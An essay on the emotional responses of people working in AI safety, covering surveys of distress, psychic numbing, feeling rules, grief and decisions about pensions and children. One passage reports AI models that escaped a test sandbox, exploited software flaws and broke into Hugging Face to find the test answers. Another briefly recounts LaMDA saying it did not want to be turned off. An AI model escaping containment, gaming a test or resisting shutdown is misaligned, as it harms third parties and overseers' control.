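Even if the two groups had identical rates of distress, the causes might differ. Yang, Cai and colleagues (2025) reanalysed Nature's 2020 data on postdocs in *How Work Affects the Mental Health of Postdocs*. Postdocs with long hours, frequent overtime and insecure jobs were more likely to have mental health problems, while those with supportive mentors, autonomy and good rewards were less likely to. Each postdoc was surveyed only once, so the researchers could not establish cause, and a depressed postdoc may take a gloomier view of their prospects. Still, the pattern makes it plausible that short contracts and poor supervision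 would harm people in AI safety as well.

The two explanations also overlap. One of Greenberg's respondents wrote that there is always more good left to do, so "no amount of work registers as enough". That person might tick guilt, burnout and trouble switching off, which look like ordinary complaints about overwork, even though they work too much because of what they believe is at stake. A programme manager in the field suspects this is why burnout can be high even among people who don't work the longest hours. Temperament may matter too. Greenberg says he has been a worrier all his life, and worriers may be more likely to choose careers in preventing disasters.

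I don't think the evidence rules out either explanation, but people in many demanding jobs share the most common complaints.

### Relief from working on the problem

Working on the problem helps some people. Rodriguez says that respondents described their anxiety falling once they started, because doing even something small was easier to bear than passive dread. The survey asked how difficult the work had been for people's mental health, and a couple of respondents complained that they had no way to answer that the work had helped. One had struggled badly with hopelessness until starting it.

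Greenberg compares this to behavioural activation, a treatment for depression in which patients resume activities they used to value, even if they expect to get nothing out of them. They usually enjoy the activities more than they predicted, which makes the next one easier. They don't first have to settle whether life has meaning. In the same way, someone who still thinks humanity may be doomed can feel better after spending a week on a useful project.

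If that is right, the most distressed believers may be people outside the field who take the danger seriously and see nothing they can do about it. Greenberg's survey did not cover them, because it was only for people who work or have worked on these problems. It could also have missed people whose distress was made worse by the work. Former workers could answer, but someone who left in despair is less likely to be reading the EA Forum.

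The relief people feel when they start work on AI safety does not settle what caused their distress either. They gain a sense of agency, but often also a salary, colleagues and a plan for what to do next, so Kelly Bene could fairly attribute the relief to the new job.

### What a survey could miss

Someone who has never formed any feeling about extinction will accurately leave "fear of death" unticked, but someone who avoids the subject may leave it unticked too. Rodriguez told Greenberg that she tends not to think about her own death or her loved ones', and that it doesn't feel real to her. If a survey asked her to name the challenges of her work, she might well not choose fear of death, and her answer would look the same as that of people who have thought about the possibility directly and are calm.

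Anonymity should help people who hide their feelings to report them, but perhaps not fully. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results* recalled taking a 2020 survey of researchers in the field. They had given a 65% probability to outcomes that they expected many respected colleagues to put at only 10%. They felt uneasy about making themselves or the community seem weird, even though they believed the answers were anonymous. If people hesitate to report a probability in a survey they believe is anonymous, some will also hesitate to report terror.

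The wording may matter as much. "Fear of death" poorly describes what Jurkovic feels about the family he no longer expects to have, or a parent's guilt about having had a second child. Such people could have ticked hopelessness, guilt or anxiety instead, or nothing at all. The true share of people distressed by the prospect of extinction could therefore be well above or below 22%.

Researchers can use a list experiment to detect hidden dread. They give half the respondents a list of, say, five ordinary problems, and the other half the same list with dread of extinction added. Everyone reports only how many items apply to them, so nobody has to admit to any particular one. If the second group averages 0.3 more items than the first, about 30% of people feel the dread. But the method is very imprecise. Getting the margin of error down to ten percentage points would probably take well over a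 thousand respondents, about as many people as the whole field employed in 2025. The method also wouldn't reveal dread that people don't admit to themselves.

### How to separate the causes

A better study would include a comparison group. The blog Donders Wonders describes a study that assessed 3,659 PhD students at Flemish universities alongside other students, highly educated employees and highly educated members of the general population. Researchers could do the same for AI safety by giving one standard questionnaire to safety researchers, other machine learning researchers and people on short contracts in unrelated fields. They should recruit from staff and fellowship lists, since an open invitation to discuss psychological challenges attracts people who have them.

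Researchers would also need to ask each person about their contract, hours and manager, and about their timelines and estimate of the risk. If belief in catastrophe causes distress, people with higher estimates should be more distressed than colleagues in similar jobs. But people who think the danger is great may work longer hours because of it. If so, adjusting for hours would remove part of the effect the researchers are trying to measure.

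Following the same people for several years would help most. Some would move from a fellowship to a permanent job while their view of the danger stayed the same, and others would keep the same job while their timelines shortened by a decade. If the first group's distress fell and the second group's hardly changed, Kelly Bene would be largely right. The researchers would have to track people who quit, because the most distressed may be among the first to leave.

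## Why believing in the danger often produces no feeling

Feelings don't always follow probabilities. Hutchinson was deeply upset when her friend's spouse was diagnosed with an illness that had a 1% chance of being fatal. By her own estimate, AI may be at least as likely to kill her family, yet she spends much of her time ignoring that danger.

Feelings seem to depend more on what a person pictures than on a probability. *Compassion Fade* (Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues, 2014) describes a sequence in which paying attention to a person in danger leads to a mental image of them, which produces a feeling that motivates helping. Hutchinson knew the family and could imagine what they might lose. A 25% chance that humanity will lose control of its future brings nobody in particular to mind. People can accept the figure, reason with it and even choose a career because of it without forming the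 image that would produce a feeling.

### Feelings that do not grow with the numbers

In psychic numbing, people's feelings don't grow with the size of a disaster, or shut down altogether. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton introduced the term after interviewing survivors of Hiroshima in 1962. Many remembered that they stopped feeling anything soon after the explosion, although they saw people dying around them and understood what was happening. Lifton thought this protected them from emotions they could not have borne. He later applied the idea to people who had never been near a nuclear explosion but lived ordinary lives under the threat of one.

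People who expect an AI catastrophe have not yet seen anything so terrible, so the psychologist Paul Slovic's work may be more relevant to them. Slovic thinks people are naturally bad at feeling differences in quantity. Each additional victim adds less feeling than the one before, and the total feeling may sometimes start to shrink at the second victim.

In one experiment by Västfjäll and colleagues, 168 Swedish students earned 70 kronor for filling in a survey and then read a letter asking them to donate some of it. They gave an average of 24.5 kronor when the letter described one hungry child and 21.5 when it described two, and they felt slightly better about giving to one. The gap was much larger among other students who only had to say what they would give, at 37.7 kronor for one child and 26.3 for two. The result with real money is weak, since a gap of that size would arise by chance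 about one time in ten. The feeling measured was also the pleasure of helping, which is not much like dread.

Related experiments have not held up well. Kogut and Ritov found that people gave far more to treat one sick child than to treat a group of eight, and felt more distress about the one, although treating the group cost the same. When other researchers repeated one of these experiments with 1,835 Americans, the number of children made no difference to donations, distress or sympathy.

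There is only doubtful evidence that careful thought can remove sympathy but not create it, an effect that could explain a good deal about a community that talks in expected values. *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007) reported that when people were taught that donors favour one identifiable victim over many statistical ones, they gave less to the single victim and no more to the many. The entry for *Sympathy and callousness* in FORRT's database of replications lists one attempt to repeat the study, by Maier and colleagues in 2024, which found no sign that people favour identifiable victims at all. If they don't, there was no extra sympathy for careful thought to remove.

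These failures are evidence against the idea that feeling collapses as the numbers rise, but they fit the more modest claim that it doesn't grow. The Americans who read about eight dying children were no more upset than those who read about one. Each of them read only one version, so nobody had decided that eight lives mattered no more than one. But if people are no more upset about eight children than about one, they are unlikely to be more upset about eight billion people than about one family.

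This would explain why extinction does not feel billions of times worse than a friend's illness, but not why it can upset someone less than the illness does, or why some people feel nothing about extinction.

### What extinction brings to mind

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked more than 2,300 people to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Most ranked no catastrophe as best and extinction as worst, although about a third of the Oxford students who answered the plain version did not. The researchers wanted to know whether people saw a bigger difference between no catastrophe and 80% dead, or between 80% and 100%. The philosopher Derek Parfit, who devised the original question, thought the second difference was bigger, because only extinction also prevents all the generations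 who might have followed. He expected most people to see the first difference as bigger, and most did.

The table shows the share who agreed with Parfit, among those who ranked the three outcomes in the expected order. Some participants answered an altered version of the question.

| Version of the question | UK public | US public | Oxford students | People whose top cause was existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
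| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras die instead of humans | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder to consider the long term | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Survivors' descendants live in a utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

More people considered extinction uniquely bad when the victims were zebras, or when people became sterile instead of being killed (though the effect of sterility was not quite statistically significant in the American sample). Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate deaths and suffering. Nobody can picture the victims of a lost future, and judged by immediate harm alone, killing 80% of humanity is already nearly as bad as killing all of it.

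Most people who put existential risk first judged extinction uniquely bad, but only 28 of them answered the plain version of the question, and the researchers asked for their judgement, not their feelings. Hutchinson also thinks extinction would be uniquely bad, though her own feelings are mostly about her son. People like her may find it hardest to feel anything about the part of the disaster they believe is worst.

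Changing the numbers does not seem to change people's priorities either. In Coleman, Caviola and colleagues' *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (2026), the median American put the chance of extinction within a century at 5%, and the median Chinese respondent at 15%. But when Americans ranked eight issues by importance, extinction came sixth, behind healthcare and homelessness but ahead of transport and car crashes.

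The researchers then asked 1,000 Americans how likely extinction would have to be before preventing it became society's top priority. Half of them first answered the same question about the death of a city of a million people. Their median answer for extinction was 9.5%, compared with 20% for the other half, but they gave preventing it no more priority over healthcare or education. A short course in expected value had no effect on priorities either. The experiment shows that people can lower the threshold they state without changing what they care about. They may simply care more about present suffering, which would not be a failure of feeling.

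In a 2008 chapter on biases in judging global risks, Yudkowsky suggested that the subject of extinction puts people into a mode of thinking they normally keep for religion, novels and films. He wrote that people who would never hurt a child will say that perhaps humanity doesn't deserve to survive. This was an observation rather than an experiment. Results from Coleman and colleagues support it slightly, since about a third of their American respondents declined to call extinction within a century bad, and around 7% called it good, though some of them may have had carefully considered reasons.

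### Convinced, but not frightened

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes the same gap in himself in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). He pictured burning cities and starvation when he thought about nuclear war, and sores and hazmat suits when he thought about pandemics, but almost nothing when he thought about AI. He once asked someone at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute how to imagine AI killing everyone, and the person answered "whirling knives".

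He found the arguments strong enough to work on, but on a gut level he still expected life to stay normal. He met some people who were terrified or depressed and many who were not, and he didn't think the calm ones were consciously protecting themselves. If he is right, they have never felt that fear or despair, so they have no feeling to hide or turn away from.

Carlsmith used to treat his own calm as a warning that the arguments might be wrong. He now gives it less weight, because people are bad at feeling in advance even what they know will happen. Young men who volunteer for a war may expect to see friends die and still be unprepared for it. Everyone knows they will die, but a scan showing they have only months left still comes as a shock. Carlsmith himself had expected language models to improve quickly, but part of him was still surprised when he tried one of the latest in 2023.

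Not feeling afraid can also distort someone's estimate of the danger. Carlsmith's example uses GPT-6, then a distant prospect. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that it will be frighteningly clever. They would put the chance of doom at 50% if they saw such a model, and at 10% if GPT-6 turned out to be less clever. Their estimate today should be 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 42%. But while the frighteningly clever model is only an idea, it doesn't alarm them, and they put the chance of doom in that case at 20% instead of 50%. That gives 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 18%, less than half of what they should estimate from the same information.

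Carlsmith thinks he made this mistake himself. In 2021 he put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that sufficiently advanced AI would exist by then at 65%. Together, these figures imply about an 8% chance of catastrophe if such AI existed, so he was in effect predicting that he would feel about 92% safe when facing machines far more capable than people. When he imagined the situation properly, he expected to be much more scared than that. He soon more than doubled his estimate.

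Someone with consistent beliefs can expect to become more worried, but only within limits. Today's estimate should equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. The probability that their estimate will later be at least x times as large therefore can't exceed 1/x, because otherwise those cases alone would push the average above today's estimate. A person who puts the risk at 1% should see at most a 10% chance of ever putting it at 10%. If they jump to 10% when a new model turns out about as good as they predicted, they probably already had enough information to worry.

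The same reasoning helps explain why some people's dread comes and goes, as it did for Hutchinson's friend on the glass bridge. One of Carlsmith's readers calculated that a consistent person should see less than a 0.5% chance of their estimate rising from 20% to 30% and falling back ten times. Yet Carlsmith and others report that their level of concern varies a lot from day to day. His friend Katja Grace, an AI researcher, suggests that people can keep only part of the evidence in mind at once. If so, looking down from the glass bridge may hardly change what the friend believes, even though it completely changes what he is paying attention to.

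### Events that make the danger feel real

Joep Meindertsma, who founded the campaign group PauseAI, says in a published conversation with Ivanov that he thought about AI safety for seven years without really feeling scared. Then he saw GPT-4 and deliberately imagined how things could go wrong in his own life. He cried every few days for about two months.

Meindertsma suspects that AI safety attracts people who are unusually good at compartmentalizing. Someone who can't think calmly about horrible possibilities is less likely to study the arguments long enough to accept them. The people most convinced of the danger would then include many who are slow to feel it.

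Igor Ivanov, a psychotherapist with clients in AI safety, compares the danger from AI to the war in Ukraine. He was living in Russia in the last days before the invasion and understood that war was possible "with logic, but not with my heart", so he was intensely shocked when it came. His fear of AI began in 2022, when he read a conversation in which Google's LaMDA model claimed to have feelings and not to want to be turned off. He had panic attacks, yet he still can't picture how a catastrophe would happen. Fear therefore doesn't require a clear image of the disaster, at least in someone who, like Ivanov, is anxious by temperament.

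Other people have needed something else to make them feel the danger. For Hutchinson it was the story in *AI 2027*, and for one of her friends it was the reaction of someone in a similar family situation. A story or a friend's distress adds very little to the case that AI is dangerous, but a jump in AI ability is also evidence that AGI may arrive sooner. Someone frightened by a new model may be starting to feel what they already believed, or may have good reason to believe something worse.

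An incident can have both effects too. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the agent carried out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend, and Hugging Face did not know which model it used. Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI said that models it had been testing were responsible.

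The OpenAI models were taking a cybersecurity test in a supposedly isolated environment. In *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company*, Bailey (2026) explains that they got onto the open internet, exploited previously unknown software flaws and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers. OpenAI called this an "unprecedented cyber incident", according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026). By late August, the OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026), an AI-generated summary, also listed escapes by models from Meta and Anthropic and an investigation by the state of Alabama.

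The models were only trying to cheat on a test, but they did what people in AI safety had warned for years that a capable system might do. They pursued a narrow goal by means nobody had intended, and this time there was a real victim. SmartBrief's *Escape from AI* called the incident "both expected and surprising", which is close to how Carlsmith felt about new models. He once dreamed that he was at the launch of a terrifyingly capable AI and thought, "it's just like they said", even though he had been giving the same warnings himself.

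The evidence that the break-in changed the mood inside the field is indirect. By the time Coxon resigned in September, Axios' reporters thought people at Anthropic and OpenAI sounded increasingly "spooked". But AI was also becoming more capable during those months, so the fear might have grown without the break-in.

Events can also affect people less than they expect, and people get used to things quickly. Carlsmith suggests that a frightening prediction may feel less frightening when it comes true, because he is still in the ordinary world, wearing the same old socks and living with the same back pain.

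### Whether the fear comes first

Valentine, a LessWrong writer who joined the rationalist community in 2011, thinks that fear often drives the belief. In a 2022 post, he did not deny that AI was dangerous, but argued that people who are terrified of it are usually covering up some other pain. In his view, thinking about the end of the world distracts them from that pain, much as drinking distracts an alcoholic, and the arguments give them a reason to keep thinking. He wrote that someone whose heart races over a danger they can't affect in the next few minutes is not seeing their situation accurately. He advised such people to stop strategising for a while and notice the fear in their bodies.

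Valentine's *Consider chilling out in 2028* (2025) describes how a group might make this worse. He speculates that some people carry distress from early infancy, which makes the world look horrifying to them. When such people meet, they confirm to one another how terrible things are. This feels a little like being comforted, but the distress remains, so they describe the danger in even stronger terms. A friend of his compared the result to a Shepard tone, a looping sound that seems to rise forever. Valentine proposed that the community stop and reconsider if the world in 2028 still felt much as it did in 2025 and people were still saying that doom was imminent.

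Some readers recognised themselves in the 2022 post. One said it described how they used to operate, and added that they still thought AI might kill everyone. Another had friends who competed to be the most worried each time a new model came out, to show how clever they were. Other readers said the description did not fit them at all, though they thought AI was likely to wipe out humanity. One worried instead that, without strong feelings, they might be lying to themselves about believing in the danger. They visualised the end of the world to see how they would react, and felt something closer to calm sadness than to panic.

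People like Meindertsma, who took the danger seriously for seven years before it frightened him, are a problem for Valentine's theory because conscious fear cannot have convinced them. Valentine could reply that the fear was unconscious. But if terror and calm both count as signs of hidden pain, almost nothing could count against the theory, and Valentine concedes that it would be hard to disprove.

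Several people also thought 2028 was a poor test. One replied that most people they knew with fairly short timelines considered 2032 to 2037 the most likely period, so they would learn little from an uneventful 2028. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, said his timelines had lengthened by about a year over the previous year, and that this had been "really nice, psychologically". His relief doesn't fit the comparison of this dread to a Shepard tone, a sound that seems to rise forever.

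Valentine clarified that he was asking what people would expect to see if emotional distress, rather than the facts, were behind the focus on doom. One sign would be that AGI repeatedly failed to arrive when the community expected it, but he thought that would be a slow and unreliable way to find out.

### Why neither calm nor fear settles the question

Valentine's parents remembered warnings that the air would be unbreathable by the 1970s, and they reacted to later alarms, from overpopulation to the year 2000 computer bug, with "this again". A long run of false alarms is a fair reason to doubt a new one, because it is evidence about how often such predictions come true. But the people who made the failed predictions might have been just as frightened if they had been right.

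A feeling is evidence of danger only if people are more likely to have it when the danger is real than when it isn't. Under Bayes' rule, evidence multiplies the odds of a claim by the probability of seeing that evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Suppose 70% of safety researchers would be calm today if AI were going to kill everyone in ten years, because nothing around them would look different yet, and 70% would also be calm if AI were harmless. The ratio is 1, so their calm doesn't change the odds. Terror that comes from an unhappy childhood doesn't change them either, since the person would feel it in both cases.

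Fear could still mislead a group by affecting which arguments its members look for and repeat. If they frighten one another into agreeing, their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent opinions. Wishful thinking can also mislead people who dismiss the danger. Ivanov's mother told him she wanted to believe he was wrong. Meindertsma and Ivanov spend much of their conversation on how people avoid the truth about AI, but they admit that people like them probably have plenty of delusions that a pair of sceptics could find.

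Carlsmith thinks feelings are some evidence. A gut reaction can draw on something a person has noticed but not yet put into words, and he generally trusts his reaction to a thing in front of him more than his reaction to the idea of it. He makes an exception for known biases. Someone with a phobia of flying knows they will be terrified on the plane, so they shouldn't raise their estimate of the chance of a crash when the terror comes. He also counts a lack of fear as evidence. If he one day meets a superhuman AI and it doesn't scare him, he will take that as a sign that he had been too afraid before.

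## No agreed way to feel about it

People unsure whether their calm or fear is reasonable usually look at how others react. After a death or a diagnosis they find a fairly clear answer, but someone who expects AI to wipe out humanity doesn't. Hutchinson thinks this is especially hard for her own community, whose members are so keen to do right by the world that they worry about having the "wrong" emotional reaction.

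### Feeling rules and social scripts

The sociologist Arlie Hochschild introduced the idea of feeling rules in a 1979 paper, "Emotion Work, Feeling Rules, and Social Structure". A feeling rule is a shared expectation about what people ought to feel in a situation, how strongly, and for how long. People seldom notice these rules until somebody breaks one and hears that they have no right to be jealous, or ought to be more grateful. A widower who feels only relief at the funeral may think something is wrong with him, and so may someone who still cries every day five years after the death of a colleague they barely knew.

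Hochschild drew on 261 accounts by students at Berkeley, some of whom described psyching themselves up or trying hard not to feel disappointed. She called this emotion work, which means trying to change the feeling itself and not just the expression on one's face. A bored wedding guest, for example, might think about the couple's happiness until the ceremony moves them.

If Hochschild is right, someone without a feeling rule doesn't know what they should try to feel. They can still feel a great deal, as Mahajan did, but they can't easily judge whether it is too much or too little. She also pointed out that the rules depend on how people interpret an event. A man who is fired has a right to be angry if he blames greedy employers, but ought to be ashamed if he blames himself. People who join the AI safety community learn a new interpretation of the future, but nobody teaches them a feeling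 rule for it.

A social script is the sequence of words and actions that people in a society know to follow after an event such as a death or a diagnosis. At a funeral, people know when to arrive and what to wear. A neighbour who hardly knew the dead man can say "I'm sorry for your loss" without worrying that it is the wrong thing to say. The widow learns from this that her grief is normal, and her employer expects her to take some time off. After a cancer diagnosis, a doctor explains the illness and proposes a treatment, and friends can ask how the treatment is going.

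### Grieving before the loss

People in the AI safety community who grieve for humanity do so before anyone has died. Families also grieve in advance when a grandmother has weeks to live, but they and her doctors agree that she is dying. A safety researcher who puts the risk of catastrophe at 25% may work beside someone who says 5% and go home to someone who has never thought about it. If the catastrophe never comes, the researcher will have grieved for something that didn't happen. Any mourning for humanity has to come beforehand, though, because nobody would be left to mourn after a catastrophe that killed everyone.

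Kenneth Doka, who studies bereavement, introduced the term "disenfranchised grief" in the 1980s for grief over a loss that a person cannot openly acknowledge or publicly mourn because others don't recognise it. A secret lover can't sit with the family at the funeral. People may tell a woman who has miscarried that she can try again. Such people have to cope with the lack of sympathy as well as the loss.

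*No-one in my org puts money in their pension*, an essay by Tobes (2024), describes a dinner in London in 2021 where a PhD student told Tobes he thought AI was going to kill him. The student said nobody in his lab took the danger seriously, which made him feel lonely and "a bit crazy". Tobes sympathised, but privately wondered whether the real trouble was loneliness from the pandemic lockdowns. A year later the student had left the PhD and felt much better, though he still thought AI would probably kill him. Tobes may have been partly right about the cause, but people don't usually doubt that a widow is upset about her husband's death.

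A reader of the essay knew nobody in real life who shared these fears. Friends took the reader seriously as a person but weren't very worried about AI, and assumed their lives would go much as their parents' had. The reader often slipped into thinking the same way. If this is common, having nobody recognize a feeling can weaken it as well as isolate the person who has it.

Doka's idea fits this reader better than it fits someone at a safety organisation, whose colleagues recognise the danger and may share the fear. The fit is still imperfect, because the people Doka described had lost something that once existed. Jurkovic comes closer to them when he mourns the family he had planned, because he has already given up that plan.

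Greenberg reminded 80,000 Hours' listeners that people have faced similar fears before. His grandfather had good reason to think that the Nazis would take over the world, and in the early 1960s many people expected a nuclear war. But his grandfather was surrounded by people who feared the same thing. Such agreement formed quickly at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. In January 2020 Tobes heard colleagues in a Westminster pub dismiss the virus as media hype, and a few weeks later he watched a housemate carry crates of canned food upstairs while the others rolled their eyes. Greenberg recalls that soon people could talk about nothing else. There may be no agreed way to feel about the danger from AI mainly because so few people agree that it is real, and less because it is new.

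### Why religion does not fill the gap

Religions have told people how to face the end of the world for thousands of years, and some religious people in the AI safety community presumably draw on that, but most of the community is secular. In the usual Christian account, God ends the world on purpose and the faithful live on afterwards, so a believer can repent, pray and even look forward to it. Greenberg thinks humanity dying through its own stupidity would be horrendous by almost anybody's values, except those of people who expect Jesus to return.

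Religious believers usually don't think they can stop the last judgement, so it makes sense for them to accept it. Someone who works on preventing extinction might worry that accepting it would mean giving up, and may also not want to sound religious. Julia Wise, in *Raising children on the eve of AI* (2024), notes that many groups have wrongly believed the world was about to end or change completely. She doesn't want to be a "crackpot" who makes the same mistake.

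A church also gives its members someone to ask. In the 1980s, the parents of one of Wise's friends asked their priest whether it was acceptable to have a child when there might be a nuclear war, and he said yes. A secular couple worried about AI can ask their friends or an internet forum, but nobody they ask has a priest's authority to settle the matter.

Wise borrows some advice from the Christian writer C. S. Lewis, who wrote in 1948 that if an atomic bomb was coming, people should be praying, working, bathing the children and playing darts when it came, not huddled together thinking about bombs. She finds this useful but thinks it says too little about trying to prevent the disaster. One of her readers suspected that survivors of the atomic bombings would consider the advice badly oversimplified.

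### A town that knew about climate change

Even when people agree that a danger is real, they may have no accepted way to bring it up in conversation. The sociologist Kari Norgaard studied a rural community in western Norway, which she gives the pseudonym Bygdaby. She did the fieldwork in 2000 and 2001, according to Hulme's *My 2011 'Climate Book of the Year'*. Skeptical Science's *Living in Denial in Norway* says the town had a population of 14,000 and was fairly isolated from the climate misinformation campaigns in the United States.

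In *Climate Change in the Age of Numbing*, Norgaard describes residents who knew and were concerned about global warming but spent their days thinking about local, more manageable things. They told her it was something they had to sit down and think about. A woman named Vigdis was often afraid, and more so the more she thought about global warming, but the fear stayed out of her everyday life. Kjersti, a teacher in her thirties, said, "We live in one way, and we think in another." Norgaard calls this a double reality, adapting Lifton's phrase for ordinary life under the threat of nuclear war.

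Norgaard thinks people learn this from one another. She draws on Eviatar Zerubavel, another sociologist, who argues that communities teach their members what to ignore, and that these things seem naturally irrelevant only afterwards. The Society of Environmental Journalists' review of her book lists some habits that helped people in Bygdaby keep their emotional balance. They followed a local tradition of not expressing messy feelings, recycled religiously, and could say that the Americans were worse.

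The lack of a customary way to talk is only part of Norgaard's explanation. In *People want to protect themselves a little bit*, she also reports that people avoided thinking about climate change because it made them feel helpless and guilty and threatened their sense of who they were. Others may have said little because they did not feel strongly about it. Norgaard cites Ketil Skogen's finding that young people in a rural Norwegian community considered global threats abstract and irrelevant. A researcher in a single town would find it hard to work out how much each reason contributed.

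Unlike the people of Bygdaby, AI safety researchers talk about the danger all day and are silent only about how it feels. Their parents and old school friends may be much more like the people Norgaard met. In 2015 she told Eugene Weekly, in *Sociologist Asks Why we Ignore Climate Chaos*, that Americans too had plenty of scientific information about climate change but "very little public discussion".

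### Children and pensions

Without shared expectations, people have to work out even ordinary decisions for themselves. Wise, who has three children, mostly imagines them going to college and having jobs, "but with better phones", and struggles to picture AI killing many people or creating a utopia. She sometimes feels like a parent in 1750 training a child to be a shoemaker just before the factories arrive. But factories took a long time to replace shoemakers, so training a child as one in 1750 would still have made sense.

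She thinks having children can still make sense because a reasonably happy life that ends early is better than no life. Most children seem to her to be enjoying themselves by about the age of one, so even another five or ten years would be well worth having. Her older children told her they were glad to be alive even if humans didn't last much longer. Her argument assumes that death is the worst that could happen. She admits she hasn't properly thought through futures involving torture or dystopia, and advises anyone undecided to think about them more than she has.

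Wise also worries that the field could develop a norm of proving one's dedication by not having children. She thinks it is fine for people to make such decisions as they like, even if they get less work done.

In the meantime Wise's family lives a little more as though life might be short, with more hugs and more travel, even when it means missing school. The children don't seem very frightened of AI. One daughter used to look out of the window for asteroids after learning about the dinosaurs, but Wise thinks the children worry more about climate change and pandas losing their habitat, because they have heard more about those from people outside the family.

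Her readers gave conflicting advice. One had decided to change nothing. Another wanted to teach practical repair skills and leave the children some money, in case hard work stopped paying. A third suggested getting children used to the idea of having only one child themselves. *The Techno Optimist's Guide to Future-Proofing Your Child* (Wallace, 2025) presents Wise's essay as expressing a new kind of parental anxiety, which no bestselling parenting expert had addressed. The parents who went to their priest in the 1980s had much the same anxiety, though AI adds the problem of what to teach a child who may never need a job.

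Pensions pose a similar problem with less at stake. At a party in London in 2022, an alignment researcher told Tobes that nobody at his organisation paid more than the minimum into a pension, despite the government's incentives, because they all doubted they would need it. Tobes spent the next few weeks wondering whether to pay in less too. A reader of the essay on the EA Forum regretted every contribution they had ever made.

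Suppose an employer adds a pound to a pension for every pound an employee saves. Ignoring investment growth, the employee should save if they think there is more than a 50% chance that they will live to spend the money and that money will still matter. Someone who sees a 25% chance of catastrophe might therefore save. But if they also see a 30% chance of a future so rich that nobody needs savings, the chance that the pension will be useful falls to 45%, below the threshold.

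In June 2023 Tobes asked about 70 people at an AI governance event to mark on a graph how likely they thought a catastrophe was and when they expected it. The largest cluster was around a 25% chance in about 20 years, and the second largest was around 75% in about seven years. People in these two groups could reasonably make opposite decisions about a pension, and neither group could get much guidance from what most people do.

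### What a missing mood shows

The researcher who had given up on his pension also admitted that he and his colleagues weren't very hopeful about controlling superintelligent AI. Tobes was struck by his cheerfulness, which might make a listener doubt that he believed what he was saying.

In *The Missing Moods* (2016), the economist Bryan Caplan argues that people should take this kind of doubt seriously. He compares the mood a view's reasonable supporters would have with the mood its actual supporters have. Modern wars almost always kill many innocent people, so a reasonable hawk would feel sorrow and constantly hope for a peaceful way out. Caplan has never met such a hawk. Those he knows of are mostly angry and macho, and he gives little weight to what they say, though he grants that they could still be right. He also applies the test to people who share his views, such as libertarians who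 sneer at the poor.

Muehlhauser (2021), in *Musk's non-missing mood*, applied the idea to AI. He and his colleagues had talked to many machine learning researchers who claimed there was a 5%, 15% or even 40% chance that AI would destroy civilisation within a few decades. Many of them didn't seem very upset or seem to be doing anything in particular about it. He contrasted them with Elon Musk, who looked sad and fatalistic when the podcaster Joe Rogan asked him about AI.

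Caplan mainly uses the test to judge whether people have thought carefully, while Muehlhauser uses it to judge whether they believe what they say. Caplan also says that people rightly trust a calm speaker more than a hysterical one, so a visibly terrified safety researcher might do no better on his test than a cheerful one.

Readers objected when Caplan's essay first appeared on Econlib. One thought it presumptuous to assume that a situation has only one reasonable emotional response, and asked whether Caplan was in constant anguish about the billions of people he believes immigration laws keep in poverty. Another pointed out that public figures choose which moods to display, so those moods often reveal little about what they think.

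The more common calm is among researchers who mean what they say about the risk, the weaker it is as evidence that a researcher is insincere. Suppose 200 researchers put the risk at 15%, and half of them mean it. If 60% of the sincere ones and 90% of the others seem calm, 60 of the 150 calm researchers are sincere. That is 40%, compared with 50% of the whole group. If 80% of the sincere ones seem calm, the figure is 47%. The higher rate of calm is plausible, since Carlsmith and Meindertsma both took the danger seriously for years without much fear.

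People's actions are probably better evidence. The man at the party was cheerful, but he worked on the problem and had stopped saving more than the minimum for a retirement he didn't expect. Muehlhauser's researchers were neither visibly worried nor doing anything specific about the danger. Someone who believes there is a 40% chance that their field will destroy civilisation can't easily make themselves feel afraid, but they can look for different work. But people keep doing many things they believe are dangerous, especially when they enjoy them or are paid well.

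### Whether a feeling fits and whether it helps

Muehlhauser expects people who sincerely believe in a catastrophe to be upset. Two well-known essays from the rationalist community seem to disagree about whether they should be. In "Feeling Rational" (2007), Yudkowsky argues that even a very strong feeling can be rational if the belief behind it is. In "Detach the grim-o-meter" (2015), Nate Soares of MIRI argues that people shouldn't use their own mood as a gauge of how badly the world is doing. He describes that part of his series as learning to "live in a grim world without becoming grim yourself", in a summary that Chartable reproduces for the audio version.

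In 2000, the philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson distinguished whether an emotion fits its object from whether it is good to feel it. A joke can be funny even when it would be cruel to laugh, and fear fits a real danger whether or not being afraid helps anyone. Yudkowsky is writing about whether feelings fit the facts, and Soares about whether they help. Someone can agree with both and think that terror would be a reasonable response to a 25% risk, but that they are better off without it.

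Yudkowsky's standard does not require terror, because a feeling is irrational under it when it rests on a false belief. He imagines an iron approaching someone's face. A person who is calm because they wrongly think the iron is cool is being irrational, and so is one who is afraid because they wrongly think it is hot. A person who knows the iron is hot and calmly steps back has made no mistake.

The same distinction came up when Rodriguez talked to Greenberg. She was drawn to the idea that constant fear was the correct way to feel because it was proportionate to the truth. Greenberg then described a thought experiment from David Burns, who helped to popularise cognitive behavioural therapy. Burns asks patients to imagine a dial that controls how much of an emotion they feel, and to decide where they would set it. He came up with it after noticing that some patients resisted therapy because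 they thought the therapist wanted to remove all their fear or sadness.

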